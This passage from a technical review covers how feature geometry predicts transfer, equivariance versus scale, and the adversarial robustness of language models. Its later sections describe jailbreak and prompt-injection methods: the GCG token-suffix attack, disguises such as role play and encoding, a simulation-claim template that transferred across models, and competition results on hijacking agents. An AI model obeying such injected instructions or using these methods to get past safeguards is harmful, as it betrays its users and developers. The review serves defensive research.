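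Alignment describes how the clouds lie relative to each other. Centre alignment is high when the centres of different classes lie in similar directions from the origin, and axis alignment is high when different classes vary in similar directions. Centre-axis alignment is high when one class varies in the direction of another's centre. For example, if dog features vary mostly towards the centre of the cat features, some dogs end up close to the cats.

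In the 2025 study, Chou and colleagues trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 with a setting that controls how much the internal features change during training. Raising this setting improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-100 probe's accuracy also improved at first, but dropped sharply beyond a certain point. This drop came with an increase in the radius of the CIFAR-100 class clouds and in their centre-axis alignment. In a ResNet-18, it came with an increase in dimension instead.

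Those measurements used the CIFAR-100 images themselves, so they describe a failure after the fact. The 2026 study measured only the CIFAR-10 clouds. Its two main warning signs were low dimension and low utility. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a network squeezes a class's cloud without making the classes easier to separate.

A low dimension for the familiar classes raises capacity, but it is a bad sign under distribution shift because a network can separate ten classes by keeping a few features that tell them apart and discarding the rest. If having wheels is enough to recognise a car, the network may lose the details that distinguish a bus from a tractor. Chou and colleagues call this overspecialisation and compare it to shortcut learning, in which a network recognises cows partly by the grass around them. The rule only holds when comparing networks that have learned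 the original task about equally well, because an untrained network also has high-dimensional clouds and is useless.

### Choosing between two sets of weights

The 2026 study then tested the markers on networks that other people had trained. The PyTorch library offers many ImageNet networks with two sets of weights, an older one and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. The study covered 20 such pairs and nine new datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. It made a prediction only when dimension and utility both clearly favoured the same set of weights.

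In one small RegNet, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0 to 79.7 per cent but lowered the probe's accuracy on cars from 54.0 to 40.5 per cent. The dimension had fallen from 11.4 to 9.2, so the markers correctly predicted that the older weights would do better on cars.

Overall, Chou and colleagues report that the markers were right 73 per cent of the time and ImageNet accuracy 37 per cent. The two figures do not cover the same comparisons. The first covers the 14 pairs for which their results list a prediction, and the second matches a count over all 20. Counting from their published results for the same 14 pairs gives a fairer comparison:

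| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct choices out of 126 |
| --- | --- |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 |
| Always the older weights | 85 |
| Higher dimension and utility | 92 |

The markers predicted transfer much better than ImageNet accuracy, which did worse than chance. But in 13 of the 14 pairs they predicted that the older weights would transfer better, so they did only slightly better than always picking the older weights. The whole difference comes from one WideResNet, for which they correctly predicted the reverse. The test mainly shows that PyTorch's newer training recipes tend to produce features that transfer less well, and that the markers can detect this. It is much weaker evidence that the markers could rank networks that differ in other ways.

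The markers also did badly on the two largest vision transformers, with 5 correct choices out of 18. For one of these, the newer weights had a lower dimension but gave better results on seven of the nine datasets and tied on another. Two networks are too few to show that the markers stop working at scale, but these results are a reason to test more large ones. Other geometric measures scored between 62 and 76 per cent, so this pair of markers is not uniquely useful.

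For corrupted images of the original classes, such as those with added noise or fog, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a fully reliable one. The link between compressed clouds and failure held only for new classes.

### Following one network through training

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report that the geometry of a network's features predicts its accuracy on corrupted images. They compared checkpoints (copies of a network saved at different stages of training), mainly of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they built a graph that links two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in feature space, and computed two numbers from it.

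They call the first torsion. It is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which images are linked, and it rises with the number of different ways to join all the images by a tree of links. The second is a kind of curvature, defined for two linked images u and v as

κ = 1 − W/d

where d is the distance between u and v, and W is the average distance that u's neighbours would have to move to coincide with v's. If W is 0.8 and d is 1, κ is 0.2. A positive value means that the two neighbourhoods are closer together than the images themselves. This is a property of the links between features, unrelated to the curvature of the loss.

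Checkpoints with lower torsion and higher curvature were more accurate on shifted versions of CIFAR-10. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.88 for torsion and 0.68 for curvature. These correlations grew stronger as the corruption became more severe, and they collapsed or reversed when Hazratian and Zia shuffled the labels before building the graphs.

Hazratian and Zia's own comparison does not support their conclusion that these graphs capture something simpler measures miss. Among the simpler measures, the average length of the feature vectors had a correlation of −0.91, and a measure of how unevenly the features spread across directions had a correlation of 0.93. The reported p-values also imply that the correlations for different measures come from different numbers of checkpoints, so small differences between them mean little.

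A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out ordinary test accuracy. Accuracy on familiar and shifted images usually rises together as a network trains, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with both. When Hazratian and Zia used torsion to pick a checkpoint for the shifted CIFAR images, they got epoch 199, which was the best and apparently also the last, so keeping the final network would have worked as well. When they used curvature alone, they got epoch 60, which had an accuracy of 71.3 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent at epoch 199.

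Both 2026 studies found some warning of failure in familiar data, but their results on corrupted images conflict. Hazratian and Zia's correlations may mostly reflect how far training had progressed. Chou and colleagues' design is a better test of whether geometry adds anything, because it compares finished networks of similar accuracy and includes test accuracy as a rival predictor.

The studies also differ on which geometry is a good sign. High curvature, which means tightly overlapping neighbourhoods, accompanied success on corrupted images, while tightly compressed clouds accompanied failure on new classes. The 2025 experiment suggests that both findings can be true, since the same change in training improved accuracy on corrupted images and ruined the features for new classes. Someone who uses a marker chosen for one kind of shift could therefore pick the wrong network for another.

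### A marker is not a remedy

Even a reliable marker would only help someone choose among existing networks. It would not show how to make a better one, because raising the marker might not improve what it predicts. For example, adding random noise to a network's features would increase their dimension without making them more useful.

Chou and colleagues leave training methods based on their markers, and extensions to language models, to future work. They cite earlier research in which training networks to have varied, uncorrelated features improved results on shifted images and videos, which is encouraging but does not establish that dimension was the cause. Chou and colleagues also found that the choice of starting weights mattered less when they retrained the whole network on the new task instead of just a probe. The older and newer weights reached similar accuracy on flowers and cars,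 although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

### Equivariance

Symmetry offers a more direct remedy when someone knows in advance how the data will change. Suppose a network draws an outline around the cat in a photograph. If we turn the photograph by 90 degrees, the outline should turn with it. A network f with this property is equivariant, which means that

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in some set, such as the four quarter-turns. For a classifier the right answer is "cat" whichever way up the photograph is, so the output should not change at all. This special case is called invariance.

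A network can be made equivariant to quarter-turns by applying every filter in four orientations. Suppose a filter's four responses to an image are 5, 0, 1 and 0. After a quarter-turn of the image they are 0, 5, 0 and 1, the same numbers moved along by one place. If the last layer adds them up, the sum is 6 both times, so the classifier is invariant. This holds for any weights and any image, including images unlike anything in the training set. The equality is exact because a quarter-turn only rearranges the pixels, whereas a 30-degree turn has to blend neighbouring pixels and makes it approximate.

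The alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on rotated copies of its images. It can work well, but it does not guarantee exact symmetry. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation over the whole set of rotations closed the gap in task performance but never made the symmetry exact. It adds that if training covers only some orientations, an ordinary network has no built-in way to extend what it learns to the others. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, the amount of data and the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. But in every class of model examined, networks were less equivariant on test and out-of-distribution data than on training data.

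Extra computation at test time can make up for some of this. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network trained with augmentation failed to reach a target error that an equivariant network reached. It matched the equivariant network when the experimenters averaged its outputs over all the transformed copies of each test input. This averaging makes the output exactly symmetric, so it is another way to build in the symmetry.

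### Fewer dimensions to learn

Symmetry can also reduce how much a network has to learn. Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Gap*, studied this with generative models that learn a shape from n sample points. The representation gap is the average squared distance from a point on the true shape to the nearest point that the model can produce. For large n it shrinks as

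J / n^(2/d)

where J is a constant and d is the intrinsic dimension of the task.

The surface of a sphere has two dimensions, so d = 2 for an ordinary model that fits its training data perfectly and can produce only the n points it has seen. Ten times the data then reduces the gap by a factor of 10. A model that is equivariant under rotation about the sphere's axis turns each training point into a circle of latitude, so it only has to learn which latitudes exist. This makes d = 1, and ten times the data reduces the gap by a factor of 100. Perera and colleagues' experiments matched both rates.

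The gain is much smaller when d is large. Their method estimates the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at about 18. With 18 dimensions, ten times the data reduces the gap by 23 per cent, and removing one dimension raises this to 24 per cent. Quarter-turns remove no dimension, because there are only four of them. At best they act like four times as much data, which would reduce the gap by about 14 per cent. Even these gains assume that the photographs come in every orientation. If nearly all of them are upright, orientation is not one of the 18 dimensions, so building in the symmetry cannot remove it.

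The theory also assumes that training and test data come from the same source, so it explains why symmetry can reduce the amount of training data needed, but not why it helps under distribution shift. That benefit comes from the exact equality, and only when the shift is one of the built-in transformations.

### Symmetry against scale

Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the best-known argument against building in such knowledge. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) summarises it as the claim that prior knowledge brings short-term gains but in the long run holds back the progress that comes from scaling up general-purpose methods. On this view, a large enough network will learn whatever symmetries it needs.

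Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this by training an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move and collide. The laws of motion do not depend on position or orientation, so the symmetry is exact as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene. They varied the training compute from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations and fitted a power law to each model's lowest loss at a given compute C:

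ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

At every budget, the equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the compute to halve its loss. The ratio of the ordinary model's loss to the equivariant model's falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. If that trend continued, the two curves would cross at about 10^27 operations, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves might never cross. Extrapolating that far is also unreliable because the largest budget was about a hundredth of what the record robust CIFAR-10 network used.

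Some of the advantage may disappear in practice. Brehmer and colleagues used theoretical operation counts, but two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. The equivariant model uses many small operations that run less efficiently on current hardware.

They also fixed the compute at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, the equivariant model was far ahead of an ordinary one trained without augmentation. Augmenting the data with random rotations, shifts and reflections closed that gap when training went through the data thousands of times. When there was enough data to see each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead. Augmentation also uses geometric knowledge, since someone has to know which transformations leave the task unchanged. Where it closed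 the gap, both models were therefore using a known symmetry, and scale had not replaced that knowledge.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found stronger evidence in favour of building in symmetry. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Models with more symmetry built in had better scaling exponents, so their advantage grew with compute, whether measured in operations or processor hours. Training an ordinary network with a loss penalty for breaking the symmetry did not have the same effect, and averaging over rotated copies at test time improved only the constant in front of the power law.

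However, their models differ in more than symmetry. Some also receive angles between atoms or pass richer geometric information between layers. In one family, allowing more detailed geometric features improved the exponent, even though every version was equivariant. Part of the better scaling may therefore come from a more expressive design. The ordinary model was basic because transformers had been unstable on this task.

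Results also differ on whether built-in symmetry helps most with small datasets, as people often expect. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), a network trained with augmentation sometimes had lower error than the equivariant version when molecular data were scarce, though the equivariant version improved faster as data grew.

### Photographs

Photographs are a harder test for symmetry, because cameras are usually upright and networks can learn from enormous collections of images. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version that was equivariant under quarter-turns and had about a sixth of the weights. They used nine datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images.

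Without pre-training, the equivariant network was better on all nine, by 10.3 points on average. The advantage shrank by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. After pre-training on ImageNet, which has over a million images, the equivariant network was 2.8 points worse. For ordinary photo classification, a large image collection replaced the built-in symmetry, much as the bitter lesson predicts.

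Network size may explain part of the early advantage, since a large ordinary network can learn poorly from a few thousand images. When Hölzl and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain fell from 11.8 points to 4.8. They read this as a hint that larger equivariant networks would gain more.

Augmentation did much worse here than in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment. Adding quarter-turns to the ordinary network's training lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points on average, probably because orientation is informative in most photographs. Accuracy fell from 29.1 to 16.0 per cent on aircraft, which are nearly always the same way up, but by less than a point on microscope images of tissue, where orientation is uninformative.

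The same fact limits what the equivariant network can guarantee. Hölzl and colleagues tried two final layers, one that makes the answer exactly invariant and one that can use the orientation. The second was 5 points more accurate on average, but it can give a rotated photograph a different label, so it loses the guarantee that makes equivariance attractive under distribution shift.

Hölzl and colleagues also tested the networks on three natural shifts, in which the new images came from a different dataset. Their gains can be set beside those on familiar test images:

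| Training data and shifted test data | Gain on familiar images, in points | Gain on shifted images, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pets, then another set of dogs | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tissue slides, then a second collection of slides | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Scenes, then another set of scenes | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The equivariant network kept about the same lead on the shifted images, so it had not just memorised its training set. Symmetry made it a better classifier in general but gave no clear extra protection against these shifts, none of which consists of rotating the images.

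### Shifts with no known symmetry

Most changes that cause errors in image classifiers are not symmetries. The transformations in a symmetry group must be reversible, as a quarter-turn is. Blur, heavy compression and fog destroy information, so no transformation undoes them. Random noise is different every time, so no single transformation reverses it. A new camera or a new way of staining tissue may change images systematically, but nobody can write down the rule in advance. Nor can anyone write down a rule for putting cows on a beach, replacing photographs with drawings, or changing an object's texture while keeping its outline, as in the tests of shape recognition.

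New classes have no symmetry either, because no transformation of a cat produces every class a future user might want to recognise. Even moving the camera around an object is not a symmetry of the image, because it reveals surfaces hidden in the first photograph. A network that takes three-dimensional shapes as input can have rotation symmetry built in, but one that takes a single photograph has to learn from examples what the hidden side might look like.

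A symmetry can be exact and still not cover the distribution shift. Tissue slides have no right way up, so rotating one changes nothing that matters to a pathologist. But slides from different hospitals differ mainly in staining and scanning, and a network that treats all four orientations alike can still depend on the colour of the stain.

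## Scale and geometry in language models

Most defences for images assume that an attacker makes a small change to each input, but text has no equivalent of a slight shift in brightness. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to swap, add or delete whole tokens. Even one token can change the right answer, as "not" often does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are also about 10^47 ways to add ten tokens to the end of a prompt.

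The geometry inside a language model is much like that inside an image network. The first layer turns each token into a vector, and the later layers compute with vectors. But an attacker who types text can produce only the first-layer vectors that correspond to real tokens.

### Attacks without a radius

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why researchers rarely limit how much an attack on a language model can change the input. They limit changes to images so that the original label stays valid, because replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. That content is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so there is no reason to exclude any prompt, and without a limit, a certificate has no radius to cover.

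Success is also harder to measure because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the output, and attacks can fool that model too. Rando and colleagues add that people still find better attacks than algorithms do, which is the opposite of what happens with images.

The best-known gradient attack on text is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to the prompt. At each step it uses the gradient to list promising replacements for single tokens, tests some of them and keeps the best. The testing is necessary because a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change.

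As with images, weak tests have made defences look strong. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original tests had found almost no successful attacks.

### Model size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of model size. It tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, or deciding which of two words is longer. Errors are easy to count in classification. Even the smallest models did well on most of the tasks before they were attacked.

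Size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. Results for the Qwen2.5 models were just as inconsistent, except on refusing harmful requests, where larger models were always more robust. The models tested on refusal had already gone through safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the difference.

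*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports no clear relation between size and robustness in reward models, which score other models' answers. Among versions with one, three and eight billion weights, the three-billion version was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert sentences into the text worked better against larger models.

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute because each example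 takes more compute to process.

The protection depended on where the attacker put the added tokens, which in training was always the end of the prompt. When the tokens came 90 per cent of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they came at the start, no model was reliably protected. An attacker can easily move a string to the front, so a low attack success rate for one form of GCG is weak evidence of robustness to attacks in general.

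### How the costs of attack and defence grow

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute a defender spends on adversarial training with the compute an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate. For every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, doubling the defender's compute would increase the attacker's by only 41 per cent.

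The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights. It also compares training, which the defender does once, with GCG, which starts again for each input. Some attacks, however, can be reused with almost no further computation.

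*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reanalysed the Pythia results and estimated that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10 per cent grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights. A model ten times larger would need about four times the defence compute. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, so even at the upper end, defence compute grows more slowly than model size. The estimate covers one family of classifiers and one kind of defence.

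Attackers can choose methods that need less compute than GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models: GCG, an attack that used a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure, and one that picked at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise the request, such as role play or encoding. The table shows the average compute per prompt, in trillions of operations, at which half of the attacks had succeeded.

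| Weights in the target model | GCG | Rewriting | Ready-made disguises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The compute GCG needs rose 20-fold, but much of that increase comes from running a larger model. Each step runs the target more than a hundred times, so with 14 times the weights, each step takes about 14 times as much compute. The compute needed for the least demanding attack rose only 2.8-fold, and that attack still succeeded against the largest model 94 per cent of the time within ten attempts. A sensible attacker would use the disguises, so the rise in GCG's compute gives little protection.

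Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. In a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training, the success rate of rewriting fell from 98 to 75 per cent, but that of GCG rose from 36 to 67 per cent.

### More compute at answer time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and writing more steps uses more compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra compute makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

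In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The rate sometimes rose first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions. Other tests used prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In most of these tests, which used a web page, longer reasoning also cut the success rate to zero.

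The researchers also gave the attacker "soft tokens", vectors that gradient descent can place anywhere instead of choosing them from the vocabulary, so the attacker could search a continuous space, as in an image attack. With no limit on their length, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the normal size, and a few were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time. When their length was capped at that of an ordinary token, longer reasoning helped the model resist, though attacks with enough soft tokens still succeeded. Ordinary users can't enter such vectors, so this test is harsher than anything most real attackers could do.

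Longer reasoning did little to stop models from answering requests for harmful information when another model kept rephrasing them. The rephrasing usually removed any sign of bad intent, which made it unclear whether answering broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the failure to this ambiguity. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it doesn't supply a missing one.

Human testers, who did not know how much compute the model was using, needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest compute setting and 22.6 at the highest. The average was close to 16 at each of the three settings in between, so the gain was uneven. An attacker may also be able to make the model reason less. A prompt designed to do this worked fairly well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview.

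*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same for 12 open models. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that one 32-billion-parameter model ignored increased from about 35 to 75 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

Examining the reasoning instead of the final answer reversed the result. In one model, the share of cases with no trace of the injected task in the reasoning fell from about 90 per cent to below 20. Every extra token is another chance for something unwanted to appear. If the chance is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of it appearing at least once is about 1 per cent over 100 tokens and about 80 per cent over 16,000. Unwanted text in the reasoning matters if the attacker can read it, or if the model can use tools such as a web browser while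 it reasons.

For models that take both images and text, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that extra reasoning at inference time helps already robust models most, and that model size does not explain the difference. Such reasoning may therefore work better alongside adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

### Attacks on commercial models

A public competition gives the broadest recent comparison of commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

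Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack still worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. Counting the scenarios where any attack worked is closer to the worst-case standard for images than averaging over attempts.

More capable models were only slightly more robust. The correlation between attack success rate and score on a hard science test was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the larger models were more robust, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had attack success rates of 8.5 and 4.8 per cent despite similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training recipe matter more than capability.

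Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while attacks that worked on the open Qwen3 model never worked on Opus 4.5. One template stating that the model was in a simulation worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. This transfer resembles the transfer of attacks between image networks, but the cause could be similar training data or instructions. The competition did not measure the models' internal geometry.

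These models date from 2025, and most ran without extended reasoning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

### Predicting errors from overlapping features

Geometry has been more useful for finding a language model's weak points than for removing them. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. They propose that a model makes mistakes when it must combine two concepts whose directions overlap. They also describe the method in a Kempner Institute post of the same name (November 2026).

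Overlap between features need not cause errors when few features are active at once, but errors can grow with the overlap if there is noise or the decoder is imperfect. Lu and colleagues assume that errors do grow with overlap in real models.

Take the question "In what year was the author of *1984* born?" The model has to find the author and then the author's birth year. The method predicts whether it will fail without asking the combined question:

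1. Ask the two simple questions separately, "Who wrote *1984*?" and "When was George Orwell born?", and record the model's internal vector at the last token of each.
2. Subtract from each vector the average for similar prompts. This removes what the prompts share, such as their format and general topic.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which measures their overlap.
4. Do this for many pairs, rank them by overlap, and test the combinations with the most overlap first.

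With more than two directions, the score is

CI = max over i of (1/k) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the a's are the k directions involved and the sum runs over every j other than i. If three directions have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the one with the most overlap has a total of 0.8, so the score is about 0.27. The absolute value means that opposite directions count as much as identical ones. That may be a mistake, because Gorton and Lewis found that small networks were less vulnerable when their features formed opposite pairs.

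Lu and colleagues first tested the score on small models that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Commands with more overlap failed more often, and the score usually predicted errors better than word frequency in the training data did. They also trained 75 models on identical data from different random starting weights. A model's own ranking of commands by score predicted its errors better than other models' rankings only about 56 per cent of the time. Most of what the score measures therefore seems to be common to all models trained on the same data rather than specific to each one.

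The main test used two-step questions whose parts Llama-3.2-3B could answer separately. The model still got 78.4 per cent of the combined questions wrong. Lu and colleagues measured the ranking by its average precision, roughly the share of flagged questions that the model got wrong, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking would score 0.784, and theirs scored 0.873. The correlation between overlap and a correct answer on individual questions was weak, at −0.21. The method can pick out a harder set of questions, but it can't reliably predict whether the model will get a particular one wrong.

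They also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in ten other languages. They compared the vector for the English question with the main directions of variation in text from the other language, which required no translation. For Llama-3.2-3B, the resulting ranking was better than chance in every language, with correlations from −0.29 for Dutch to −0.08 for Chinese. Results were similar for two larger models, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B.

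The method requires some manual choices. The researchers identified the groups of similar prompts by inspecting plots. They chose which layer to use by checking predictions against a tenth of the data, so someone has to run some combined questions first. Without the subtraction in step 2, the prediction for two-step questions was slightly worse than chance. The models have at most 14 billion weights, and nobody has shown that moving the directions apart would prevent the errors.

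Adversarial Concept Search looks for ordinary questions that are hard for a model. Despite its name, it involves no attacker, so it is closer to the markers of failure under distribution shift than to GCG. It could save effort in choosing what to test or which training data to collect. A useful next step would be to compare it with the model's confidence on the two simple questions, which is easier to measure than angles.

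### Training on internal representations

Some defences change the geometry directly. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which train a model so that its internal vectors for harmful content become perpendicular to the original ones. A second term in the loss keeps the vectors for harmless content close to their original positions. The method is meant to interrupt harmful output whatever the prompt, so developers don't have to list possible attacks in advance.

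A related approach is adversarial training on the model's internal vectors, where the attacker can follow the gradient smoothly instead of jumping between tokens. Howe and colleagues note that this finds adversarial examples with less compute than GCG, and so could shift the balance of compute in the defender's favour. Rando and colleagues list such training among the main defences for language models, but say the original tests of some of the listed defences overestimated their robustness.

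### Perceptual manifolds for text

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that perceptual manifolds, the sets of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, are also vast for text. For any next token, they think there are probably exponentially many gibberish sequences after which a model confidently predicts it. This is a conjecture, as they made no measurements on text. GCG can find gibberish that works, but this does not show how much of it there is.

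Token sequences have no dimension in the usual sense, so a test could count them instead. It would fix a length, say 20 tokens, and find the share of all possible sequences after which the model gives a chosen token a probability above 0.9. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 sequences. If one in 10^10 qualified, there would be about 10^84 qualifying sequences, as many as if about 18 of the 20 tokens could be chosen freely. Ordinary text is far more restricted. If each token had about 20 plausible successors, there would be about 10^26 ordinary sequences, equivalent to between five and six free tokens.

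Random sampling would almost never find a sequence that gives the chosen token a high enough probability, but the share of such sequences can be estimated in stages. The first stage starts with random sequences. Each stage keeps the half that give the chosen token the highest probability, then changes them at random without letting that probability fall below the cut-off for that half. About 33 halvings are enough to estimate a share of one in 10^10. The random changes have to continue until the sequences no longer depend on their starting points, or the result will reflect the starting noise, as it did for ordinary image networks.

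A large count would not confirm the conjecture, because it could include sequences where people would make the same prediction as the model. For example, most people would expect "Wednesday" after 17 random tokens followed by "Monday, Tuesday". People would therefore have to judge a sample of the sequences to estimate how many give them no reason for the model's prediction. To connect the result to robustness, researchers would then have to test whether, among models of similar size and confidence, those with fewer such sequences are harder to attack.
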